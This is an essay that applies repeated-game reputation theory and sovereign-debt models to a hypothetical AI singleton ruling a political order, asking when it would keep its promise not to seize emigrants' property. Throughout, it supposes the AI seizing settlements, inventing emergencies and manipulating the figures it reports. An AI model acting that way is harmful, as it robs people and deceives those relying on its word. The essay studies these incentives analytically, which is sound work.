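# Reputation as a Restraint on a Power That Has No Peers

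## The promise not to seize, and when a future relationship makes it worth keeping

Economists use "reputation" to mean what others expect of a party because of its past conduct, and the future dealings that depend on this expectation. They use it to explain why parties keep promises that courts can't enforce. A foreign lender has far less recourse against a government that stops paying than a customer who can sue a cheating shopkeeper. Yet governments often pay, perhaps because they would lose future credit if they defaulted. Similarly, any ruler whom nobody can compel may keep a promise because breaking it would end dealings worth more than whatever the ruler could seize.

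Most of this theory concerns parties that have equals, such as firms with competitors or states borrowing from many lenders. A ruler without equals is the extreme case, and an AI system in that position would be a concrete example.

### An enforcer that lets people leave

Suppose that one AI system, the enforcer, upholds a political order. It keeps the peace, protects property and has no rival. Its founding terms guarantee that anyone who dislikes the order may leave with their property, and that the enforcer will not seize what these leavers take or later build. In the early years the enforcer gives up almost nothing by keeping this promise, because the leavers own only a few habitats and some machinery, scattered and hard to collect. Two generations later they have mines, power plants and stores of refined metal, and the enforcer's reach has grown too. Seizure is now both possible and profitable,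 so the enforcer gives up much more by keeping the same promise.

Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine strong enough that nothing could thwart its plans. Bostrom imagines one such machine that goes almost undetected in daily life and acts only as "a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions", such as security. The enforcer in the running case is roughly this kind of singleton.

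In Bostrom's usage, a world government on Earth would not count as a singleton if independent space colonies lay within its reach. So if the enforcer is a singleton, the leavers are still within its power, and they are independent only because it lets them be. Bostrom also lists what limits the damage when one state among many goes wrong. Other states may overtake or invade it, some of its people may emigrate, and better-run societies may serve as a model for reform. He argues that these protections would not operate in a bad singleton. The exit guarantee restores emigration, but only for as long as the enforcer allows it, which raises the question of whether the enforcer has any reason of its own to keep the guarantee.

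### What a seizure would cost the enforcer

The usual tool for this question is the repeated game, in which parties face the same choice every period and can base their decisions on what happened before. In each period the leavers decide whether to deal openly with the enforcer, and the enforcer decides whether to seize. The leavers can be different people each time. Economist Luís Cabral's *The Economics of Trust and Reputation* (2002) models a seller who could cheat on quality. The model works equally well with one long-lived buyer or with an endless line of buyers who each purchase once, provided that later buyers can see the history. Most people leave a political order only once, so the version with one-time buyers fits better here.

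Suppose the leavers follow a trigger strategy: they cooperate until the other side cheats, then refuse to deal with it again. Let G be the enforcer's one-time gain from a seizure, minus the cost of carrying it out and what honest dealing would have brought in that period. Let b be the benefit it draws from good relations in each later period, such as trade, inventions that leavers share, or not having to search for assets that frightened people would hide. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the enforcer gives to a benefit one period later relative to the same benefit now. With δ = 0.9, a benefit of 10 counts as 9 today if it comes next period, and as 8.1 if it comes the period after that.

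If the enforcer keeps its promise for good, the later benefits are worth bδ + bδ² + bδ³ and so on without end. Call this sum S. Everything after the first term is the same series delayed by one period, so S = bδ + δS, and solving for S gives bδ/(1−δ). If the enforcer seizes, it gets G and loses all of that. Keeping the promise is therefore worthwhile when

G ≤ bδ/(1−δ).

If G = 100 and b = 5, the condition becomes 100(1−δ) ≤ 5δ, so δ must be at least 100/105, or about 0.952. The value of the future rises steeply with δ, from 45 at δ = 0.90 to 95 at δ = 0.95 and 495 at δ = 0.99. If a period is a year, the enforcer will seize if and only if it discounts the future at an annual rate above b/G, which is 5% here.

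The threshold depends only on the ratio of G to b, so staying small does not in itself protect the leavers. If they keep their settlements half as large, and G and b both halve, the threshold stays the same. Cabral finds the same for a borrower who might run off with a loan. If the full loan is too tempting, a smaller one is no safer, because the borrower's profit from continued credit shrinks in proportion. The threshold rises when G grows faster than b. If the leavers' property doubles, so that G is 200, while b stays at 5, the required δ rises to 0.976.

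The condition also has to hold at every date, not just on average. Cabral shows that when the returns on a borrower's investments fluctuate, default is most tempting in lean periods, because honest borrowing yields least then. A lender who can't count on a more patient borrower has to lend less at those times. Similarly, leavers would need to hold less that the enforcer can seize whenever it has least use for them, which is easier to do with a bank balance than with a mine.

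The discount factor reflects both the enforcer's patience and the chance that the relationship ends. If an enforcer with δ = 0.98 sees a 3% chance each period that the leavers die out or drift beyond reach, it should weight the next period at 0.98 × 0.97. That is just under 0.951, slightly too low for the promise in the example to hold.

The economist Mancur Olson made a similar calculation for human rulers in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). Roving bandits plunder and move on, while a "stationary bandit" settles, monopolises theft and takes it as regular tax, because subjects who keep part of their output go on producing. But Olson argued that an autocrat who expects a brief tenure gains more by confiscating any asset whose tax yield over that tenure is less than its total value. Ignoring discounting, an asset worth 100 that yields 5 a year in tax is safe only from a ruler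 who expects to last at least twenty years.

A singleton that can prevent every threat to its supremacy may expect to last far longer than that, and an AI system has no natural lifespan to limit how far ahead it plans. Its δ might therefore be very close to 1. At δ = 0.9999, a benefit of 0.02 per period would outweigh a gain of 100. This is probably the best argument for reputation as a restraint on such a ruler, though it requires that b not shrink over time.

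It also requires that the enforcer get some benefit b, and the comparison with Olson's ruler is less reassuring here. He spares his subjects because he taxes them. If people who have left under a guarantee of exit pay the enforcer no tax, b has to come from something else and may be small.

*Are stationary bandits better?*, a 2006 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, objects that much of Olson's argument treats the ruler as something like a profit-maximiser, which is a poor description of Stalin or Mao. The same objection applies to the enforcer, because G and b stand for whatever its objectives reward, which need not be wealth. A system meant to prevent some catastrophe might gain nothing from the leavers' metal and a great deal from closing their laboratories.

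### Why the condition is not enough

The folk theorem in economics describes which outcomes patient players can sustain in a repeated game. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a version for players who discount the future. Each player has a lowest payoff to which the others can hold them, however well they respond. If the players are patient enough, any feasible outcome that gives every player more than that minimum can arise in an equilibrium of the endlessly repeated game, meaning a set of strategies from which nobody gains by departing alone. With more than two players, the result also requires a technical condition. Fudenberg and Maskin require the strategies to remain an equilibrium after a breach, so that whoever is supposed to punish wants to.

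In the simplest case, people who face a singleton can meet that requirement without any strength, because the punishment can consist of what each side would do anyway if they met only once. Leavers who expect seizure do best to hide their property or build nothing, and an enforcer that expects no further dealings does best to take what it finds.

The lack of peers matters instead in the clause about the lowest payoff. The benefit b is the difference between what the enforcer gets on good terms and what it gets when everyone else does their worst. If the enforcer can supply itself with everything the leavers used to provide, it loses nothing when they do their worst. Then b is zero, and no amount of patience will make restraint worthwhile.

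Even where b is large, the theorem shows only that restraint *can* arise. *Reputations in Repeated Games*, a survey by the economists George Mailath and Larry Samuelson (2013), gives a small example. A firm meets a new customer each period and chooses high or low effort. The customer chooses between a customised product, which is worth having only if effort is high, and a standard one. If the customer trusts the firm, high effort earns it 2 and low effort earns it 3, but only once. When nobody trusts the firm, it makes low effort and earns 1. So G is 1, b is 1, and full trust needs a δ of at least one half. Yet a sufficiently patient firm may end up with any average payoff from 1 to 2, where 1 is what it earns if customers never trust it.

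Applying this from firms to the enforcer is an inference, but the same structure holds. The game that allows lasting restraint also has an equilibrium in which the leavers expect to lose whatever they build, so they build little, and the enforcer has no reason to spare it. Each side's expectations lead it to act as the other expects. There may also be arrangements in between, where the enforcer robs some settlements but people keep leaving because their chances are still better than if they stayed.

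If the inequality fails, restraint cannot be stable whatever the leavers expect, because they can do nothing harsher than refuse permanently. If it holds, the outcome depends on what everyone expects, and the inequality does not help predict that.

Cabral distinguishes expecting someone "to do something" from believing someone "to be something". He prefers to call the first "trust" and only the second "reputation", but most writers use "reputation" for both.

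On the first reading, the leavers know exactly what the enforcer is, and they expect restraint because it would lose more from a seizure than it gained. They then learn nothing from a long clean record, even a century of kept promises. As Mailath and Samuelson point out, the game that follows any history is identical to the original game, so however often a firm has worked hard, its customers have no theoretical reason to think high effort is more likely now than at the start.

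On the second reading, the leavers don't know whether the enforcer is honest, meaning that it keeps promises even when it would gain by breaking them. Its record is now evidence, because each year of restraint makes its honesty more credible, and this gives a dishonest enforcer a motive to imitate an honest one. The condition G ≤ bδ/(1−δ) applies to the first reading. It breaks down if both sides know when they will last deal with each other, but doubt about honesty can sometimes sustain promises even then.

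### What peers do for the mechanism

A peer is another power that could punish the ruler, hold its assets, or trade with it in place of those it has cheated. Peers also observe and remember how the ruler behaves. The economic models assume that such peers exist. A singleton has none, but the absence of each role has a different effect, and one of these absences may help the leavers.

A peer that could blockade or invade would add a penalty P to the cost of seizure, and the condition would become G ≤ P + bδ/(1−δ). With P = 40, the δ required in the example falls from 0.952 to 0.923. Without a peer, P is zero and restraint is harder to sustain, but losing future dealings deters seizure as much as before.

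A rival power has two opposing effects on the enforcer's incentive to keep its promise. It gives the leavers somewhere to take their trade after a seizure. Without a rival, leavers who refuse to deal with the enforcer may be left in autarky, living on their own resources, and may not hold out for long. But a rival also gives the enforcer a replacement supplier, so it could rob the leavers and buy the same goods elsewhere. A singleton that robs the only people who make a thing has nobody else to buy it from, which makes b larger. Which effect is stronger depends on whether the enforcer needs anything that it cannot make for itself.

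Losing the witnesses can do the most damage, because the trigger strategy works only if later leavers learn what happened to earlier ones. If a seizure comes to light with probability q, the expected loss is q times bδ/(1−δ). At q = ½ the example needs a δ of at least 0.976, and at q = 0 no degree of patience is enough. Leavers can do some of the watching themselves if they can reach one another through channels the enforcer does not control. Cabral describes sellers who cheat under one name and reopen under another, which destroys trust unless a new name costs enough to establish. Leavers have an advantage over those sellers' customers, because a singleton cannot trade under another name and any surviving memory of a seizure will attach to it.

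## The Eaton–Gersovitz model, in which default costs future credit

Economists who want to know whether reputation alone can make a party keep its promises often study governments that borrow abroad, because little else could make them pay. Aguiar and Amador (2013), in *Sovereign Debt*, call weak enforcement the defining feature of such debt. Eaton and Gersovitz (1981), in *Poor-Country Borrowing in Private Financial Markets and the Repudiation Issue*, explain that the borrower's courts may refuse to hear a creditor's case, and that courts in the creditor's own country may also refuse on the ground that states are immune from such suits. They add that a creditor who wins still has to find assets to collect. *The Economics and Law of Sovereign Debt and Default* recounts how sovereign immunity has weakened since, but according to *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt*, the assets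 that most poor countries hold abroad are trivial compared with what they owe.

A government can usually pay its debts, so lenders care mainly about whether it wants to. Eaton, Gersovitz and Stiglitz (1986) point out in *The Pure Theory of Country Risk* that a country's debt is almost always smaller than the assets its government and people own. The enforcer is in a similar position, since it can nearly always get by without taking the leavers' property.

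### Repaying or defaulting

Eaton and Gersovitz model a country whose income rises and falls, for example with its harvests. Its people prefer steady consumption, so it borrows when income is low and repays when income is high. When a repayment is due, the government can pay or default. If it defaults, no lender ever deals with it again, and it must live in autarky, consuming whatever it earns each period.

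Auclert and Rognlie (2014), in *Unique Equilibrium in the Eaton-Gersovitz Model of Sovereign Debt*, give the modern statement of this choice. Let y be current income, D the debt now due, u(c) the utility of consuming c, and δ the discount factor. A prime marks next period's values, and E is the average over the incomes that might occur. If default does no harm except to end credit, its value is

A(y) = u(y) + δE[A(y′)].

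A government that repays can take out a new loan. It receives Q now for promising to pay D′ next period, when it will again choose between repaying and defaulting. The value of repaying is therefore

R(y, D) = max { u(y − D + Q) + δE[ max{R(y′, D′), A(y′)} ] },

where the government picks the D′ that makes the whole expression largest. It repays if and only if R(y, D) ≥ A(y).

R falls as D rises, because a larger repayment leaves less to consume. A does not depend on D, since a defaulter pays nothing however much it owed. So for each level of income there is a largest debt that the government will repay. Lenders who know the borrower's circumstances won't knowingly lend more than it would ever repay, even at a higher interest rate. Eaton and Gersovitz remark that raising the rate for a past defaulter only encourages it to borrow more money and default on it.

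Eaton and colleagues use a simpler version of the model, in which default brings a fixed penalty P in the next period. Lenders who need interest at rate i can safely lend up to P/(1+i). With no penalty they lend nothing, so there are no defaults to observe. Similarly, a century without seizures could mean that the enforcer's promise works, or that nobody has relied on it enough to build anything worth taking. A borrower who wants a bigger loan gains from a bigger penalty, so an enforcer that wanted people to settle within its reach would have a reason to make itself easier to punish.

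### An example with alternating income

Suppose income alternates between 1.2 in good periods and 0.8 in bad ones, utility is the natural logarithm of consumption, and the interest rate is zero. The country borrows 0.2 in each bad period and repays it in the next good one, which keeps consumption at 1. Since log 1 = 0, the value of always repaying is 0.

If the country defaults in a good period, it consumes 1.2 at once, then 0.8, then 1.2, and so on. The value of this is

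(log 1.2 + δ log 0.8)/(1 − δ²).

The denominator is positive, so repaying is at least as good when log 1.2 + δ log 0.8 ≤ 0. That requires δ ≥ 0.1823/0.2231, or about 0.817. A bad period without credit hurts more than keeping the 0.2 helps, but it comes one period later, so a government impatient enough to have a δ below this threshold defaults.

Lenders can still lend safely to a somewhat less patient government if they make smaller loans. At δ = 0.75, the largest loan the country will always repay is about 0.115. Below δ = 0.667, no loan is safe, because even the smallest repayment costs the country more than the next loan is worth.

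Steadier income makes the threat weaker:

| Income in good and bad periods | Loan that holds consumption at 1 | δ needed for that loan | δ at or below which no loan is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 and 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.659 | 0.429 |
| 1.2 and 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.817 | 0.667 |
| 1.1 and 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.905 | 0.818 |
| 1.01 and 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.980 |

Cabral's borrower was no safer with a smaller loan, and the borrower in this model is less safe when its loan shrinks because its income has become steadier. Halving the swings in income halves the loan but cuts the benefit of smoothing to about a quarter. A government with δ = 0.8 could borrow almost 0.18 if its income swung between 1.2 and 0.8, and nothing if it swung between 1.1 and 0.9.

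This result depends on the lenders and the borrower both knowing the borrower's future income. When income is uncertain, Eaton and Gersovitz find that greater variability has an ambiguous effect. It makes exclusion from credit more painful, but it also makes a run of bad years more likely, and debt that falls due during such a run is hard to repay.

An enforcer with large stores and many sources of supply is probably close to the case in the bottom row of the table. It may well be patient enough to meet the 0.990 threshold, but the promise it then keeps covers a loan of only 0.01. The leavers' mines might be worth many times anything it needs from them in a bad year.

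The ban also has to last, but lenders have often readmitted defaulters. Grossman and Van Huyck note that letting a borrower recover its reputation has the same effect as making it less patient. In the example with incomes of 1.2 and 0.8, no degree of patience deters default if lenders return after the defaulter has gone through four or fewer bad periods without credit. If they return after five, deterrence requires a δ of about 0.90. People who shun the enforcer after a seizure would likewise have to keep shunning it through several periods in which it wanted something from them, and some of them might not live that long.

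### Excusable default and excusable seizure

The model so far treats every missed payment as a breach of trust. Grossman and Van Huyck (1985), in *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim*, thought this fitted the history badly. Defaults tended to come in recognisably bad times, they were usually partial, and governments could often borrow again soon afterwards. Grossman and Van Huyck concluded that lenders had expected to be paid less in bad times and had priced the loans accordingly. They call such a shortfall excusable default, and argue that a government loses its reputation only through repudiation, which means refusing to pay what lenders expected in the circumstances.

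A small change to the earlier example shows this. A coin toss now decides whether income is 1.2 or 0.8 each period, and the country borrows 0.2 every period against a nominal debt of 0.4. In a good period it pays the 0.4 and takes a new loan of 0.2, which leaves it 1 to consume. In a bad period it pays nothing, takes the new loan and again consumes 1. It defaults completely half the time, but lenders get back 0.2 on average for every 0.2 they lend, so they break even at zero interest. The loan now works as insurance, but it takes more patience to sustain, with a δ of about 0.90, because a good period no longer guarantees that a bad one comes next.

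In this arrangement, the temptation to repudiate is greatest in good times, when the most is due. When the debt is fixed and income is uncertain, Eaton and Gersovitz instead expect default in bad times, because each unit of consumption is then worth more. A guarantee never to seize anything is like the fixed debt, because it requires the same restraint in an emergency as in an ordinary year. The enforcer is therefore most likely to break it in an emergency.

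A seizure could be excusable if, for example, a solar storm wrecked the enforcer's power grid and the enforcer took a settlement's spare reactor to keep a city's air supply running. The leavers might have agreed to this beforehand in exchange for a benefit in normal times, such as free protection. If so, the seizure need not change what they expect from the enforcer in future. Taking the same reactor because it had become worth having would be repudiation.

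The analogy is weakest where Grossman and Van Huyck assume that everyone can verify how bad things are. Aguiar and Amador warn that a government may manipulate its economy or the figures it reports, so a contract that forgives bad outcomes can encourage them. Atkeson's *International Lending with Moral Hazard and Risk of Repudiation* (1987) showed that when lenders can't see whether a borrower invests or consumes the money, the best available incentives must include recurrent debt crises, which means lenders can't accept every excuse. The enforcer may control most of the instruments that would show whether its grid had failed, and a singleton's claim of poverty is less believable than a coffee-growing country's.

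A workable exception would probably have to depend on something the leavers can check themselves. They may never learn whether the emergency was real, but they can see whether the enforcer returns the reactor and pays for its use. If it reliably does both, it gains little by inventing emergencies.

### What a ruler borrows from people who leave

The enforcer does not borrow money, so the model applies to it only if leavers advance something else of value and then rely on it to leave them alone, which takes the place of repayment. They do this when they invest in mines it could take, work on projects within its reach, tell it what they own or have discovered, or settle where it can find them.

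Investment has the closest parallels in the literature. Eaton and colleagues describe a model in which a government can expropriate foreign investors, but only foreign investors can replace the captured equipment when it wears out. They also describe tenants who could run off with the harvest but would have to leave the land behind and would get no other land to farm. In both cases the loser keeps control of something the cheat will need again. An AI system able to govern a whole order could presumably repair a captured mine, and then neither parallel would help the leavers. Withholding their effort wouldn't help them either if machines can do the work.

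Information is different, because the enforcer can't easily take what it doesn't know about. Frightened people can keep their discoveries to themselves and scatter to places that are hard to watch. If the enforcer's purpose is to prevent some catastrophe, honest reports from distant settlements may be the advance it values most. It can't stockpile these reports, because last year's don't cover a laboratory that opened this year. But better surveillance would make them less valuable.

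How much the enforcer trades with the leavers is a poor guide to how much it would lose if that trade ended. Eaton and colleagues note that a country may borrow heavily and still lose little from exclusion from credit, if it doesn't greatly mind swings in its income. Similarly, the enforcer might buy all its platinum from the leavers because they are the cheapest source, but lose little if it had to mine its own.

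The threat of exclusion also works only if each side will keep benefiting from the other. Eaton and colleagues use this point to reject the common idea that poor countries repay because they need money for development. Such a country borrows until further capital earns no more than the interest rate. After that it only makes payments, so it has no reason to continue them, and lenders who foresee this never lend. Leavers who open up a new region for the enforcer could be in the same position as those lenders. Once the mines are running, they may have nothing further to offer and still want the enforcer to hold back. Their claim is safer if they keep supplying something new each period.

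Even if the enforcer wants future dealings, it loses them only if the other potential leavers withhold them. Crawford (1987), in *International Lending, Long-Term Credit Relationships, and Dynamic Contract Theory*, distinguishes agreements that only the injured partner enforces from those that outsiders help to enforce by shunning the cheat. The Eaton–Gersovitz model relies on outsiders. Its lenders compete until they earn no profit on a loan, so they lose nothing by refusing one. But someone desperate to leave the enforcer's order gives up a great deal by staying, and may accept the risk of seizure. Settlers who already have property within the enforcer's reach might also keep dealing with it in the hope of saving that property, much as banks sometimes lend more to a struggling debtor to protect earlier loans.

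The model must also assume that a defaulter cannot save. In the example, a country that kept its 0.2 and stored it for the next bad period would suffer much less from losing credit. Crawford calls the ban on saving arbitrary, and Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff later based a general objection to reputation on the same weakness. Eaton and Gersovitz knew that a country could hold gold or build irrigation dams, but they argued that creditors may confiscate assets held abroad, which leaves a defaulter with poorer ways to save. The threat of confiscation protects lenders who deal with an ordinary country, but a singleton has no creditors strong enough to confiscate anything, so it can keep its savings wherever it likes.

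## The Bulow–Rogoff theorem, and why a defaulter may not need its lenders

In *Sovereign Debt: Is to Forgive to Forget?* (1988), Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff examined the Eaton–Gersovitz argument when a defaulter can save. They assumed that nobody would ever lend to a defaulter again but that it could still buy financial assets by paying for them up front. They proved that lenders who rely on reputation alone should then lend nothing, and in the version published in 1989 they claimed this holds "under fairly general conditions". If the same reasoning applies to the enforcer, its promise to the leavers may be worth very little, however long it expects to rule.

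The assets in question are cash-in-advance contracts, in which the buyer pays now and the seller pays out later. The payout may depend on events, such as the size of the harvest, but it is never negative, so the buyer never owes anything more. Bank deposits, treasury bills and prepaid insurance all work this way. Only the buyer has to trust the other party, and Bulow and Rogoff assume that courts in the seller's country will make the seller pay.

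### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 states that in any equilibrium the country's debt is never above zero. "Debt" here means the expected present value of all the payments the country will make to its lenders under whatever understanding they have, with new loans counted as negative payments. The understanding may excuse the country in bad years, as in Grossman and Van Huyck's account.

Call this debt D, and let W be the market value of everything the country will ever earn, including its current income y. The country can't pay more than it will ever have, so D never exceeds W. So there is a smallest fraction k, between 0 and 1, such that D ≤ kW in all possible circumstances. This k is the country's debt limit as a share of its wealth. Suppose k is above zero. In some circumstances the debt will come close enough to the limit that D ≥ k(W − y), and the country should default then.

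Let p be the payment due in a given period and r the interest rate. Instead of paying p to its lenders, the country deposits with a new investor

x = p − D + k(W − y).

Since D is at least k(W − y), the deposit is no larger than the payment would have been. In the next period the investor pays out

z = kW − D,

where D now stands for what the country would have owed if it had kept repaying. The country then makes another deposit by the same formula, and so on without end.

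The investor can accept these terms because the payout is never negative, so the investor never has to collect money from a known defaulter. The investor also pays no more than the market return on the deposit, on average. Wealth left after subtracting this period's income grows at the rate r on average, so the expected value of next period's W is (1 + r)(W − y). Likewise, the expected value of next period's D is (1 + r)(D − p). Putting both into the formula for z gives an expected payout of (1 + r)x.

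In each period after the default, the country takes out z and puts in x, so its net outlay is x − z = p − ky. If it had kept repaying, it would have paid p, so defaulting lets it consume ky more in each of these periods and at least as much in the period of default. Lenders who foresee this won't let the debt get that high. Lowering the limit doesn't help them, because the same argument applies for any positive k.

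The country whose income alternates between 1.2 and 0.8 this time faces an interest rate of 5%. It borrows 0.20 in each bad period and repays 0.21 in the next good one. At the start of a good period its wealth, W, is about 21.1, so its debt of 0.21 is just under 1% of W, the highest that share ever gets. The country therefore defaults in a good period and opens a bank account.

| | Good period | Bad period |
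|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.200 | 0.800 |
| If it repays | pays 0.210 | borrows 0.200 |
| Consumption if it repays | 0.990 | 1.000 |
| If it defaults | deposits 0.198 | withdraws 0.208 |
| Consumption if it defaults | 1.002 | 1.008 |

The defaulter consumes more in both kinds of period, by about 1% of its income. Discounted at 5%, these gains add up to 0.21, exactly the debt it defaulted on. In general, the country's total gain equals its lenders' loss, because it makes all its later trades at market prices.

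The timing of a default matters because the country needs something to deposit. If it defaulted in a bad period, it would give up a loan of 0.20 and have no repayment to withhold and deposit. Once the debt reaches its limit, the lenders expect to receive more than they pay out from then on, so the country has already had any net benefit it could get from them. Bulow and Rogoff note that the first deposit may be quite small and still buy at least as much insurance as the old lenders provided.

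The proof's only assumption about the country's preferences is that it prefers more to less, and investors need not know anything else about what it wants. This makes the theorem unusually easy to apply to an AI system, whose objectives might be very different from a human government's.

### Why patience does not help

Harold Cole and Patrick Kehoe gave a simpler version in *Reviving Reputation Models of International Debt* (Minneapolis Fed *Quarterly Review*, 1997). A government has a project that needs one unit of goods every second period and returns A units one period later. The government starts with nothing, so it has to borrow the first unit. It deals with "Swiss bankers", who honour every contract they sign and will take deposits from anyone, including governments that have cheated them. The bankers and the government share the discount factor δ, and competition sets the repayment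 on a one-unit loan at 1/δ.

With δ = 0.9 and A = 1.5, a government that always repays receives 1.5 from the project every second period, pays its lenders 1.11 and consumes the remaining 0.39.

Now suppose the government defaults when the first repayment is due. It consumes 0.60 of its 1.5 and deposits the remaining 0.90, which grows to 1 by the time the project needs funding again. The project returns another 1.5, the government divides it the same way, and it never needs another loan.

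In the earlier example without savings, a sufficiently patient government repaid. Here the defaulter comes out ahead at every discount factor below 1. Its gain in each cycle is 1/δ − δ, which is 0.21 at δ = 0.9 and 0.02 at δ = 0.99. But a more patient government also gives more weight to later cycles, so the discounted total is 1/δ in both cases, which is again the debt it failed to pay.

Cole and Kehoe explain that once the government holds one unit, its good relationship with the bankers is worth nothing to it. In the condition G ≤ bδ/(1−δ), this means the benefit b is zero, so a long horizon is no reason to trust an enforcer in the same position.

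### What sanctions can secure

Real governments do borrow, and Bulow and Rogoff thought they repaid because creditors could hurt them directly. In that case, by Theorem 2, D can never exceed Π, the expected present value of everything that sanctions would cost the country from now on. If sanctions would cost 3 a year, starting at once, and the interest rate is 5%, Π is 63. The most that lenders can safely lend is then 63, whether the country has a perfect repayment record or no record at all.

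The proof applies the earlier argument to the part of the debt above Π. When this excess is near its own limit, the country defaults, accepts the sanctions and uses the rest of the money to buy cash-in-advance contracts. It is better off even after the losses from the sanctions.

Bulow and Rogoff add that Π may be too high a limit, because a country can often bargain its creditors down. Creditors would usually rather accept part of the money than obstruct the country's trade. In their companion paper, *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt*, the country can always consume its own output instead of exporting it, so creditors can never extract more than its gains from trade. If a unit of its output is worth 1 at home and buys 1.25 units of foreign goods, creditors can take at most 0.25 per unit exported.

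Bulow and Rogoff also suggest that if governments repaid because of reputation, lenders should be as willing to have disputes heard in the borrower's courts as in their own. Yet Aguiar and Amador report that governments typically issue international bonds in major financial centres such as New York and London, whose courts then have jurisdiction.

Those courts have been of limited use to creditors. *The Economics and Law of Sovereign Debt and Default* reports that one creditor won a judgment for $725 million after Argentina's default in 2001. Creditors tried to seize Argentine assets, including $105 million of central bank reserves in New York, but failed. Central bank reserves usually have legal immunity, and some governments have placed money with the Bank for International Settlements in Switzerland for further protection. A few creditors have done better. Panama paid one of them $71 million,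 almost its full claim, because court orders threatened a privatisation and a new bond issue. On this evidence, defaulters can often keep savings abroad, as Theorem 1 requires, and direct sanctions may be too weak to explain why governments repay. Cole and Kehoe accept Theorem 1 but reject the conclusion that only sanctions can support lending, because a default might also damage the government's other relationships.

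Nobody can impose sanctions on a singleton, so its Π is zero. The leavers' only protection is then the benefits they provide, and the theorem implies that a benefit gives no protection if the enforcer can replace it without using more resources.

### A warehouse instead of a bank

A singleton has no Swiss bankers either, but a defaulter may not need them. *The Economics and Law of Sovereign Debt and Default* lists insurance, foreign investment and storing output as substitutes for credit. In *Reputation Spillover Across Relationships With Enduring and Transient Benefits*, Cole and Kehoe state the condition even more broadly, saying that reputation can't support borrowing if the government, whatever its past actions, has access to "an adequate savings technology."

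Suppose the country in the original example of alternating income, where the interest rate was zero, also has a warehouse that keeps grain perfectly. In a good period it defaults, stores the 0.2 it owed and consumes 1. In the next bad period it takes out the 0.2 and again consumes 1. It can keep storing and withdrawing grain this way for ever, so the warehouse replaces the loan and the country loses nothing by being excluded from credit.

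If what the defaulter stores also grows, default is strictly better. Suppose it can plant the grain and harvest 5% more the next period. It needs to put aside only 0.190 to have 0.2 when income is low, so it consumes an extra 0.010 in every good period.

The threat regains some force if the warehouse loses part of what is stored. With no storage, the country needed a δ of about 0.817 to repay the loan of 0.2. If the warehouse loses 10% of its contents each period, and the defaulter chooses how much to store, the threshold rises only to about 0.83. At a loss of 1% it is about 0.92, and it approaches 1 as the loss approaches zero. So storage undermines a patient government's promise to repay only when the losses are very small.

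How much the enforcer needs the leavers therefore depends heavily on what they supply. Refined metal keeps almost perfectly, so an enforcer could store centuries' worth of it. Electricity is harder to store, but the enforcer can store fuel and build spare reactors instead. An enforcer that can build its own mine when it needs metal doesn't have to store any, and it needs the leavers' mine even less than one with a full warehouse does, although building the mine will take resources.

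### Which assumptions hold for the enforcer

According to *Reputation Spillover Across Relationships* (Kehoe and Cole, 1996), Bulow and Rogoff's argument requires that the government have only one debt relationship and that it be able to earn the market return on its savings however it has behaved. The second condition holds in Bulow and Rogoff's model because of several assumptions about the borrower and the world around it, some of which clearly fail for a singleton. Whether that helps the leavers depends on how the proof uses each assumption.

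Bulow and Rogoff's borrower is small, so it can save as much as it likes without moving the world interest rate. It can also insure more easily, because its bad years need not be bad years elsewhere. Aguiar and Amador state explicitly that investors will price a country's risks as if they were risk-neutral when the country is small and its shocks are unrelated to the rest of the world's consumption. An enforcer that runs most of the economy lacks these advantages of small size. If a solar storm damages every power grid at once, nobody has spare electricity to supply, even if an insurance contract requires it.

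Such an enforcer has to insure itself, and storage is a poorer substitute for insurance than for a loan. Suppose a coin toss decides whether income is 1.2 or 0.8 in each period. Fair insurance would keep consumption at 1 permanently. Storage that only preserves its contents can't do that, because a long enough run of bad luck will empty any stock. If stores grow by 5% a period, a stock of 4 units is enough, since the growth alone covers a shortfall of 0.2. But the enforcer must first accumulate those 4 units, which are twenty times the shortfall, whereas the defaulter in the theorem could start with a single missed payment.

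This gives the leavers some protection while the enforcer's stores are small, if their settlements can supply it in emergencies that don't affect the settlements. The protection weakens as the stores grow. A seizure could also fill the stores all at once. It would end the settlements' help, but the enforcer would no longer need it.

Because investors compete, a defaulter can buy from one what it used to get from another. The leavers might compete in the same way. If twenty settlements mine platinum and the enforcer robs one, the other nineteen can still supply the enforcer, unless they agree to refuse.

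However, the enforcer would find it harder than a defaulting country to buy things for cash. A country that has defaulted endangers only people who lend to it, so sellers who are paid in advance are safe. The enforcer could pay for a shipment of platinum, then take back the payment and seize the mine as well. People who had seen it seize property might refuse to trade with it on any terms. Bulow and Rogoff's borrower has no comparable power over its investors. In this one respect, the enforcer's reputation may matter more than a small country's, but only for things it can't take by force.

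In the theorem, foreign courts protect the defaulter by making investors honour their contracts with a country that has broken its own. Cole and Kehoe, in *The role of institutions in reputation models of sovereign debt*, found that the result depends critically on this protection. If bankers can default on what they owe a government, the government gains lasting benefits from a good relationship with them. Kletzer and Wright (1998), in *Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter*, likewise show that lending can survive when nobody can make a binding commitment and goods can't be stored.

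The enforcer has no outside court but hardly needs one, because it runs the courts in its own order and can make an insurer there pay. It also has no reason to fear theft of what it stores. It can bind others without being bound itself, the same imbalance that foreign courts create for Bulow and Rogoff's borrower.

The assumption of finite wealth rules out a kind of pyramid scheme. If a country's income grew as fast as the interest rate, W would be infinite and the country's debt might grow for ever. It could repay each loan out of a larger new one and would always have more to gain from the next. With 3% growth and 5% interest, W is finite, at 52.5 times current income.

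For the enforcer, a comparable arrangement would require each generation of leavers to offer it more than the last, with the offers growing as fast as its savings. This might happen during a long expansion, but probably not forever. Even if settlers spread through space in all directions at a constant speed, the territory they reached would grow only with the cube of the time elapsed. Savings that earn any constant positive rate of interest eventually grow faster than that. If the return on savings is zero, W is infinite for any steady income and the proof no longer applies, although the perfect warehouse shows that a defaulter may still lose nothing.

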